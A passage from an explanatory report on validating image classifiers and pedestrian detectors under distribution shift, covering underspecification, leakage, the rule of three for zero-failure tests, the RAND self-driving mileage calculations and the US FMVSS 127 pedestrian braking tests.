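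Their second explanation, that the training data contained too few people in too few kinds of scene, has better support. Cascade R-CNN trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of web photographs with about 23 people per image, scored 3.4% on Caltech, much better than the 6.2% it scored after training on Caltech itself. The best results came from training first on Wider Pedestrian, a large collection of surveillance and street images, and then on EuroCity Persons. That detector scored 2.5% on Caltech and 9.7% on CityPersons, better in both cases than the same design trained on the dataset used for the test.

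*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) had reported a similar result. A detector trained on INRIA, a small collection with beaches and mountains as well as streets, missed 50% of pedestrians on Caltech. The same design missed 61% after training on KITTI, a larger dataset whose scenes look more like Caltech's. The paper also concluded that detectors keep their ranking from one dataset to another, but by 2020 this was no longer safe to assume. Of the seven detectors trained on Caltech, the newer Faster R-CNN ranked sixth on Caltech and second on CityPersons.

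Training on the more varied CrowdHuman dataset instead of Caltech nearly halved Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate on Caltech, but raised it from 7.4% to 11.2% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall. Children are more likely than adults to be that small in an image. A manufacturer that compared only overall miss rates would have chosen the detector that was worse at finding small pedestrians.

*Pedestrian Detection*, a follow-up by Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), put a Swin Transformer, then a recent kind of image network, inside Cascade R-CNN. On Caltech, it missed 8.0% after training on Caltech and 9.1% after training on CityPersons, a smaller drop in performance than the older version's. But when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, it missed 41.9%, against 36.5% for the older version. It also did worse than the older version after training only on the web and surveillance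 collections. Hasan and colleagues suggested that researchers had not yet learned to tune transformers as well as older networks. The result is a poor guide to today's transformers, but it shows that a better benchmark score did not guarantee better performance after a large change of setting.

### Skin, tissue and retinal images from new sources

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on very diverse data, and add a small classifier for their own task. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues tested this approach on medical images in *HypCBC* (2026). They left the foundation model DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the added layers. For skin, they trained on two groups of skin types from Fitzpatrick17k and tested on the third. For breast tissue, they trained on images from three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth. For diabetic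 eye disease, they trained on two datasets of retinal photographs, validated on a third and tested on a fourth.

| AUC | Ordinary training | HypCBC |
|---|---|---|
| Skin types I–II, absent from training | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Skin types III–IV, absent from training | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Skin types V–VI, absent from training | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Breast tissue, test hospital | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Retina, validation dataset | 0.87 | 0.87 |
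| Retina, test dataset | 0.78 | 0.80 |

HypCBC, their own method, places images in a curved space meant for hierarchical data. It uses a very compressed summary of each image to discourage the classifier from relying on details of the image's source.

The middle skin types may have been the easiest to leave out of training because the remaining data included both lighter and darker skin. When types V and VI were left out, the network had to classify skin darker than any it had trained on. The scores don't show how much accuracy the network lost because a group was left out, since that would require a comparison with a network trained on all three groups and tested on the same images. The experiment also doesn't test performance in a new clinic, because all the images come from the same two online atlases.

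The retinal results show the risk of relying on one external validation. With ordinary training, the network scored 0.87 on one unseen dataset and 0.78 on another. The first score may be slightly inflated because developers use validation data to make choices during training, but a difference this large suggests that the two datasets also differ in difficulty. A company that validated its product only on the first dataset would have little idea how it would perform on the second.

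Even if a training method was designed to handle new settings, the network it produces still needs testing. Di Salvo and colleagues included ten existing methods of this kind, and their average AUCs on the skin images ranged from 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.81 for ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had similarly reported that carefully done ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across seven datasets. HypCBC did better on the skin images, but other groups would need to repeat that result.

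### Networks that tie on the ordinary test

A network's weights start at random values, and the computer shuffles the training images at random, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. These networks usually score about the same on a test set drawn from the training domain, so developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They show that these networks may not do equally well outside that domain. For example, the data may be compatible with recognising a melanoma by its border, its colour or some feature of the camera, and the held-out score doesn't show which version will work elsewhere.

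Ten networks trained to grade diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of the final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more from network to network on images from a camera type that was absent from training than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the unseen camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller number was unlikely to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

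Two of the ten networks had almost the same relationship between score and actual disease as each other on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different relationships on the fifth. With the same threshold, they could refer very different numbers of patients at a clinic using the fifth camera.

Their result for skin is less certain. They trained ten networks to classify skin conditions from photographs and measured accuracy separately for each Fitzpatrick type. For some skin types, accuracy varied more from network to network than it did overall, but scores are always less stable for small groups. To allow for this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and checked how much accuracy varied in random groups of the same sizes.

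| Skin type | Images | Probability of this much variation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The lack of a clear difference for type V is not reassuring, because 109 images are too few to reveal anything but a very large one.

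If the finding holds, a test result applies only to the set of learned weights that was tested, not to the next network the same program produces. Suppose a car maker finds that its detector misses people in wheelchairs, adds 500 examples of them to the training data and trains again. The new network may detect wheelchair users and keep its overall score, yet perform worse in rain. The car maker therefore has to repeat the rain test and every other stress test the old network passed.

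Training several networks also helps to find the cause of a failure. If all ten respond to surgical ink, the training data probably lead them to use that shortcut, and the developer should remove the ink or collect images without it. If three of the ten ignore the ink, the existing data are enough for a network to learn to ignore it, and the developer could choose one of those three. The developer would then need to test that network on fresh images, since it may have passed by luck.

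### Whether accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

Some evidence supports a more optimistic view. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each inside and outside its training domain. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many kinds of shift. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

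The table gives R² for the line, a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies on the line. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Change from training to test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to new photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
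| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pre-trained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs with plain random noise | not stated | 0.44 |
| Breast tissue to a new hospital | not stated | no precise line |

A line doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. Miller and colleagues first convert each accuracy with a function called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In their simplest theoretical model,

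Φ⁻¹(accuracy outside) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(accuracy inside)

where k depends on the shift. With a k of 0.7, which they use in a simulation, a model that is 90% accurate at home is about 82% accurate outside, and one that is 95% accurate at home is about 87% accurate outside. Better models do better in both places, but the one with 5% error at home still has about 13% error outside.

The theory treats the two classes as round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together or widens each one, which makes them harder to separate by the same factor for every classifier. It also pushes them in a random direction, but in so many dimensions that direction almost never matches one that a classifier uses. Accuracies inside and outside the training domain stop following a line when the shift affects some directions more than others, because classifiers differ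 in which directions they rely on.

Miller and colleagues checked this with the noisy photographs. Plain noise varies equally in every direction, while natural photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding plain noise changes the shape of the clouds. When they instead added noise that varied in the same pattern as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Accuracy in the training domain may well be a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital or with a new camera, since these change particular colours and textures. In the breast-tissue images, the hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the samples. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, and altering the training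 images more heavily only reduced it.

Di Salvo and his colleagues' newer networks all had an AUC of about 0.98 at the test hospital in the same collection, so foundation models may have made this shift much easier to handle. But AUC measures only how well a network ranks the images. If a new stain raises every score, the ranking can stay the same while a fixed threshold flags far too many samples.

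The optimistic and pessimistic findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from simple classical methods to modern networks, with widely varying accuracies. D'Amour and colleagues retrained one design 50 times, obtained networks with nearly equal accuracy, and found that this accuracy was a poor guide to which would perform best on corrupted images. A network with 95% accuracy in its training domain is therefore likely to perform better outside it than one with 80%. Accuracy is much less help in choosing between candidates at 95.1% and 95.3%, which is the choice a developer usually faces shortly before release.

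In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in several real datasets where networks that did better inside the training domain did worse outside it. In such cases, developers who choose a network by its accuracy inside the training domain will miss the networks that work best outside it.

Even where the line holds, it usually predicts average performance, which can hide a group on which the network does badly. The satellite result shows that a line can also exist for the worst-served region. But fitting a line for a subgroup requires testing many models on labelled cases from that subgroup, and a manufacturer with those cases could simply measure its own product on them.

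### How these tests can mislead

Leakage makes a test look external when part of it is not. In medical data, the usual cause is splitting a collection by image instead of by patient. Wen and his co-authors found more than nine images per person in the public skin collections that reported both image and patient counts. Suppose a developer puts a random fifth of all images in the test set, including one of a patient's nine images. The chance that none of the other eight is in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. When a patient appears in both sets, the network can recognise the patient's skin or the same mole from another angle. The remedy is to keep all of a patient's images in the same set and to search for near-identical images in case the same lesion appears under two names.

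For driving data, the developer should assign whole streets or cities to either training or testing. Two datasets may still show similar scenes. Hasan and colleagues point out that EuroCity Persons and CityPersons are strikingly similar in region, image resolution and camera position, so training on one and testing on the other is a milder test than testing on images from Los Angeles. Foundation models add another risk, because their training images may include public test images. A manufacturer can avoid this by testing on newly collected images that it has never put online.

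Inconsistent labels can make a network look worse than it is. Caltech and CityPersons fix the proportions of every pedestrian box, and CSP's design constrains the boxes it draws in a similar way. EuroCity Persons has no fixed proportions. Suppose a detector draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around a person seen from the side, and the new dataset's annotators drew one 19 pixels wide and equally tall. Even if the boxes share a centre, they overlap by only 47.5%. Under the usual 50% overlap threshold, the detector gets one miss and one false alarm for a person it has found. This may partly explain why CSP did badly on EuroCity Persons even after training on it.

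Wrong labels limit the score that a correct network can reach. Di Salvo and colleagues note that about 22% of the labels in Fitzpatrick17k may be wrong. If so, a network that was always right would agree with only about 78% of the labels, and one that had learned the same mistakes would score higher. Before blaming the network for a low score on external data, a tester should have someone relabel a sample of the images counted as errors, using the product's own labeling rules.

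Repeated use of the external set is harder to detect, because each test looks legitimate on its own. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 100 melanomas from another hospital. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 95%. The developer then reports 95% as an external result, although the chosen version is no better than the other 19. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing between versions, because without one nobody can compare results fairly.

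The breast-tissue and retinal tests described earlier are sounder because they use one unseen source for making development choices and another for the final score. A manufacturer can go further by having an outside party hold the final test set and limit how often anyone may run a network on it. The manufacturer should fix the network and its threshold before the first run. If the product fails and the manufacturer uses the test images to repair it, those images become development data, and the next version must be tested on images from a new source.

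## How many test cases are enough

A test on fresh images from a new place may still contain too few cases to support a conclusion. Suppose a detector is tested on 500 pedestrians in a new city and detects all of them. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 on average would still have about an 8% chance of detecting all 500. The number of cases a test needs depends mainly on how low an error rate the manufacturer wants to demonstrate and how many errors occur during the test.

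### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a detector has the same chance, p, of missing each pedestrian, and that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. After a perfect test, the tester can rule out any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. The usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5%, so the largest value the tester can't rule out is the solution of

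(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This value is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. After 500 encounters without a miss, it is 0.6%. To show fewer than one miss in 10,000 encounters, the detector needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who often read reports of operations with no complications. Eypasch's group took the rule from a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician Hanley and stated it for samples of more than 30.

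The 95% means that a detector whose true miss rate was exactly one in 10,000 would pass this test about one time in 20. A detector that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good we could expect the detector to be before testing it.

If the detector misses anyone, the tester sets the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer to 0.05 and solves for p. For one miss, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05, and the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n. For two misses, it is about 6.30/n. The table shows how large a test must be to support a limit of one miss in 10,000, and how often a detector with a miss rate below that limit would pass.

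| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | over 99.9% |

Allowing no misses gives the shortest test, but a detector with half the permitted miss rate would still fail it more than three times in four. To be likely to pass, a manufacturer needs either a detector much better than the requirement or a much longer test that allows some misses.

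The manufacturer also has to set the number of allowed misses in advance. Suppose it plans for 30,000 encounters, but extends the test to 47,400 after one miss and to 63,000 after a second. A detector exactly at the limit would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer retrains the network to fix the misses, the test has to start over, since the retrained network may have new faults.

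### Twenty melanomas on dark skin

The same calculation gives a lower limit on sensitivity. A classifier with sensitivity s has probability s^20 of flagging all 20 melanomas in a test set. Setting this to 0.05 gives s = 0.861. So a company whose product flagged all 20 melanomas in a test on dark skin could claim, with 95% one-sided confidence, only that the product's sensitivity on dark skin is above about 86%. If the product missed one of the 20, the lower limit would fall to 78%.

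The sensitivity a test can support rises slowly with sample size. Detecting all 48 malignant lesions on dark skin in the DDI collection would support a sensitivity above 94%. Showing a sensitivity of 95% requires 59 cancers with no misses, or 93 with one. Even a classifier with a true sensitivity of 99% would miss at least one of 59 cancers, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time.

Collecting these cancers from ordinary patients would be very slow. Suppose one lesion in ten at a group of clinics is on dark skin, and one in 200 of those is a melanoma. The clinics would have to photograph 118,000 lesions to collect 59 melanomas on dark skin. They would also collect enough benign lesions to measure specificity very precisely.

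A company would do better to collect confirmed cases of melanoma on dark skin from many hospitals' records, if the photographs match those its product will receive. It can use these cases to measure the product's sensitivity, but not to estimate what share of the product's flags will be correct in use.

### Groups that rarely appear in ordinary use

Suppose children at night make up 0.1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians, and the manufacturer wants to show that its detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The manufacturer needs 3,000 such encounters without a miss. If it tests on whichever pedestrians its cars happen to pass, it will need about 3 million encounters to include that many children at night. At 200 pedestrians per car per day, that would take 50 cars 300 days. If it deliberately films children at night, it needs only 3,000 tests.

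Targeted tests are staged, so they may lack the variety of real encounters. Volunteers may walk in a straight line, under the same street lamp, with no parked cars. Random driving is still useful for learning how often each kind of encounter occurs and for finding kinds that nobody thought to stage. To estimate the overall miss rate from targeted tests, the tester multiplies each group's miss rate by its share of real encounters and adds the results. A plain average would give far too much weight to rare groups, such as children at night.

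Random tests also make it easy to miss poor accuracy in a small group, because the overall score can still be high. Suppose a product makes five errors in 1,000 random test cases, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Ten of the cases come from a group that makes up 1% of users, and four of the errors are in those ten cases. Accuracy is then 60% in that group and 99.9% for everyone else.

Breaking the score down by group would reveal the four errors, but with only ten cases, the group's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Measuring it to within ten percentage points would take about 92 cases from the group, or about 9,200 cases drawn at random.

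Testing every group separately also makes a good detector more likely to fail by chance. Suppose the manufacturer requires 3,000 encounters without a miss in each of 20 groups. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 in every group, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing for any one group but only a 0.25% chance of passing for all 20. If the manufacturer instead allows five misses in about 10,500 encounters per group, the same detector passes for all 20 about 98% of the time. A fair test for each group therefore requires more than three times as many encounters as the rule of three gives.

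It would also be wrong to calculate an overall upper limit by adding up the groups' limits, weighted by how common each group is. Suppose all 20 groups are equally common and the detector has no misses in 3,000 encounters with each. The weighted sum is one miss in 1,000 encounters, whereas pooling all 60,000 encounters gives a limit of one in 20,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule of three, warning that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. It also warns against comparing figures calculated by different methods. A new detector with no misses in 10,000 encounters has an upper limit of three in 10,000. It would look worse than an old detector that missed ten people in 100,000 encounters, but only because the first figure is a worst case and the second an average.

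### Estimating how often something new will turn up

A tester can also estimate how often a product will meet a type of situation that never occurred in the test. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

This works because, if one case is removed at random, the remaining cases lack its type only when that type occurred exactly once. The share of cases whose type occurred once therefore estimates how often the next case will be of a new type.

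Suppose a car records 10,000 random encounters, and the tester sorts them into types such as "adult pushing a bicycle in rain". Forty types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If another 15 types occur exactly twice, a standard uncertainty formula gives a range of about 0.24% to 0.56%. At the estimated rate, a fleet with a million encounters a year would have about 4,000 encounters of types that were absent from the test.

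The network may still detect the pedestrian or lesion in these encounters. If it detected all 40 of the one-off cases without having trained on them, it has shown some ability to handle new kinds of cases. By the rule of three, it misses at most 3/40 of such cases. Multiplying 3/40 by 0.4% gives a limit of three misses in 10,000 encounters, the same limit that 10,000 encounters without a miss would give directly.

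The estimate is more useful after a developer has repaired the network. Suppose the network missed 20 of the 40 one-off cases, the developer added them to the training data, and the new network gets all 10,000 encounters right. New types will still make up 0.4% of encounters. If the network still misses half of them, its true miss rate is at least one in 500, even though its perfect score seems to support a rate below three in 10,000.

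The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides encounters into types. If every coat colour makes a new type, far more types will occur only once, and if every encounter counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%. The tester should therefore set the sorting rules before looking at the data, and base them on differences that could plausibly affect the network. The tester also has to leave out targeted tests, because the tester chose how often each type would occur in them.

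### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure calculation concerns whole self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance R of a mile without a death was 1 − 0.0000000109. For confidence C,

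n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95%, this is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the easiest version of the question because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to answer harder versions.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles |
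|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion |
| Death rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion |
| Death rate below the human rate, if it is truly 5% lower | 215 billion |

The second figure is so large because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. The last two figures give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5 billion miles, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting that a fleet was 20% safer.

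*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial distribution, and it matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But it matters a great deal for a fleet much safer than human drivers. For one with 90% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that a test allowing one death in 435 million miles would pass such a fleet about 92% of the time. Showing that such a fleet is safer than human drivers could therefore take hundreds of millions of miles instead of billions.

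The blog Driverless Future also corrects RAND's use of deaths, which aren't independent of each other because one crash can kill several people. The blog gives figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. Counting crashes instead of deaths lowers the rate for human drivers and raises the required distance by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Their successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million early in July.

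However, these miles included at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car ran over him. Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance is 435 million miles, and with two it is 578 million. Waymo states that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

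The national death rate is a poor benchmark for a city fleet, and it also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, which a fleet could have shown it matched by driving 173 million miles.

Tesla's fleet has driven much further, at 9 billion supervised miles. But a supervising driver can take over before a crash, so those miles measure how safe the car and driver are together. They can't show how often the software would have killed someone by itself.

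Waymo also could not have used most of its miles to decide whether to deploy, because it gathered them by running a taxi service, after it had judged its cars safe enough to carry passengers.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. The 3,000 tests of children at night are not independent if the manufacturer films 30 children 100 times each, because a child whom the network misses once is likely to be missed again. A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent tests:

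equivalent tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per child and ρ measures how similar the results for one child are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m at 100 and ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 59 independent tests. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. Filming 1,000 children three times each would be equivalent to 1,500 independent tests at the same ρ. Tests that share a street, camera or clinic can also have similar results, which reduces the effective number of tests in the same way.

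The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, explaining that dividing them would reduce its statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has made roads safer, but it gives weaker evidence about the current version. If the current version had driven only the most recent 50 million miles, without a death, the upper limit would be about six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

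Future use also has to resemble the test. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 2,000 at night. In a summer test with 5% of encounters at night, it misses about one in 29,000 overall, well within a limit of one in 10,000. In winter, with 30% of encounters at night, the same detector misses about one in 6,400, which exceeds the limit. More summer driving would have made the estimate of the summer miss rate more precise, but that rate would still have been too low for winter.

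Finally, the tester has to notice every miss. If the people checking the footage find only half the misses, 30,000 encounters with no recorded miss support an upper limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters. Unnoticed misses are a particular concern in shadow mode.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agreed with Koopman in December 2025 that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a check on optimism. If the evidence is too thin to support a claim even when nothing changes, it is too thin in practice. That seems the right way to use the rule of three. A manufacturer that has tested 5,000 encounters can't claim a miss rate of one in 10,000, whatever else it assumes about its sample.

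### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might be allowed less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, so 1,000 copies running day and night would need 342 years.

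They also rejected the idea that engineers could avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. If a car's camera and radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated, the car overlooks only one person in a million. But the misses may be related, since both sensors may have trouble with a small child. Checking that they fail together only once in a million encounters takes 3 million encounters, as many as testing the combined system directly.

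Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a tester ought to believe after a perfect test. If the tester starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After a test with no failures, the chance of running for another period of the same length without a failure is only 50%. A fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would therefore have about an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. A tester who has run a system for a thousand hours without failure can be confident that it will run for a million only if they largely believed this before the test.

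Cars are a somewhat easier case than aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, and large fleets can now drive that much. But the invented braking budget described earlier allowed only one dangerous run of misses per million situations in which only the braking function could prevent a collision. Showing that a system stays within that budget would take 3 million such situations, and a test fleet rarely encounters one. Engineers have proposed three ways around this problem, each of which requires an additional assumption.

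Prior evidence is one factor in how many test cases are enough. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor faults Kalra and Paddock for considering only the miles a car has driven, since no company would build one without first taking many precautions. Bayesian methods combine this earlier evidence with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that earlier evidence is especially valuable when a test has produced no failures, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions.

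Conservative Bayesian methods ask for only a small part of a full prior belief and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose that, before any driving, engineers are confident to degree θ that a fleet's death rate is at most ε. They want to become 95% confident that it is at most p, which is higher. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if they are right and just above p if they are wrong. The number of miles they need without a death is then approximately

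n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the 95% confidence level, which means odds of 19 to 1. In the table, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of p.

| Confidence beforehand that the fleet is ten times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

If the engineers are already 90% confident, they need to drive just over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. But the driving only raises their confidence from 90% to 95%, and the rest comes from whatever justified the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993. The method is useful because it makes the engineers state their prior confidence, so an assessor can ask what supports it. That support might come from a good record for similar systems or thorough targeted testing, but it should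 not come from a developer's general faith in its product.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and recommends using all the available information, on the principle that "it is better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for someone choosing between options for themselves. When the manufacturer supplies the prior and other people bear the risk, a worst-case calculation seems safer.

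Another approach is to count a more common event instead of the rare one. Americans had about 71 reported injuries for every road death in Kalra and Paddock's data, so a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human injury rate. A developer might also count near misses or sudden braking. This works only if the rates of the two events rise and fall together. A car won't brake suddenly for a pedestrian the network never detects, so it could rarely brake suddenly and still be dangerous.

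In the earlier example, where 5% of pedestrians are hard cases, the network misses a given pedestrian in one frame about 10% of the time and in two consecutive frames about 4.4% of the time. A tester who assumed that each further frame reduced the chance by the same proportion would predict that the network misses about one person in 19,000 for ten consecutive frames, but it actually misses one in 57.

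Simulation can also produce rare events on demand. If a child steps out from behind a parked car once in 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in two of 1,000 simulated cases, the estimated rate is two collisions per 100 million miles. This estimate is reliable only if we know how often the situation occurs and the simulated car fails as often as a real one would. It also leaves out situations nobody thought to simulate.

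Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, such as speeding. But a set of crashes caused by people can't include the kinds that only a machine would cause. And if a simulator gives the driving software each pedestrian's position directly, the test bypasses the perception network.

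## Required tests and road results for pedestrian detection in vehicles

No test track can supply millions of dangerous encounters, so regulators ask for evidence that manufacturers can produce, which depends on whether a person or the car is driving. When a person drives and the car brakes only in an emergency, a regulator can set a short list of track tests with a pass mark. No list of tests could cover everything a driverless car has to handle on the road, so the newest international rules require its manufacturer to argue that the whole vehicle is safe and to keep checking after release.

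### The US tests for pedestrian braking

In May 2024, the US regulator for road safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a rule called FMVSS 127, in which the letters stand for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. It requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the standard includes tests in darkness. NHTSA expected the whole standard, which also covers braking to avoid other vehicles, to save at least 362 lives a year.

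In the pedestrian tests, a car drives towards a dummy and must stop or slow without touching it.

| What the dummy does | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
| Child comes out from behind parked cars on the right | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult runs across from the left | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
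| Adult stands in the car's path | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
| Adult walks ahead of the car, in the same direction | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |

The adult dummy is built like an average man and the child dummy like a child of about seven. Both have moving legs. The middle of the car's front would normally hit the walking adult. An extra daylight test moves the collision point to a quarter of the way across the front, which gives the car less time to react. With this test, there are 12 combinations of movement, position and light.

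The child pedestrian test leaves the detector very little time. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 19 metres to stop. At full speed, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, while the child moves 1.9 metres. To stop in time, the car has to react while the child is still about a metre outside its path. NHTSA corrected this test in November 2024 because it was harder than intended for very narrow cars.

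Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow repeat runs, for example by passing a car that avoided the dummy in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, and also refused to permit contact at up to 10 km/h (Federal Register, 2024). The manufacturers' version would have been much weaker, because a car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 85% of the time.

But a single-run rule can also fail a good car. If NHTSA tested each of the 12 combinations at three speeds, it would make 36 runs, and a car with a 1% chance of hitting the dummy in each run would fail at least one about 30% of the time. Even if the runs are independent, passing all 36 would rule out only average failure rates above about 8%. Manufacturers therefore need very reliable cars to be confident of passing, but a pass shows only that a car can usually avoid these dummies.

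### Conditions that the US tests leave out

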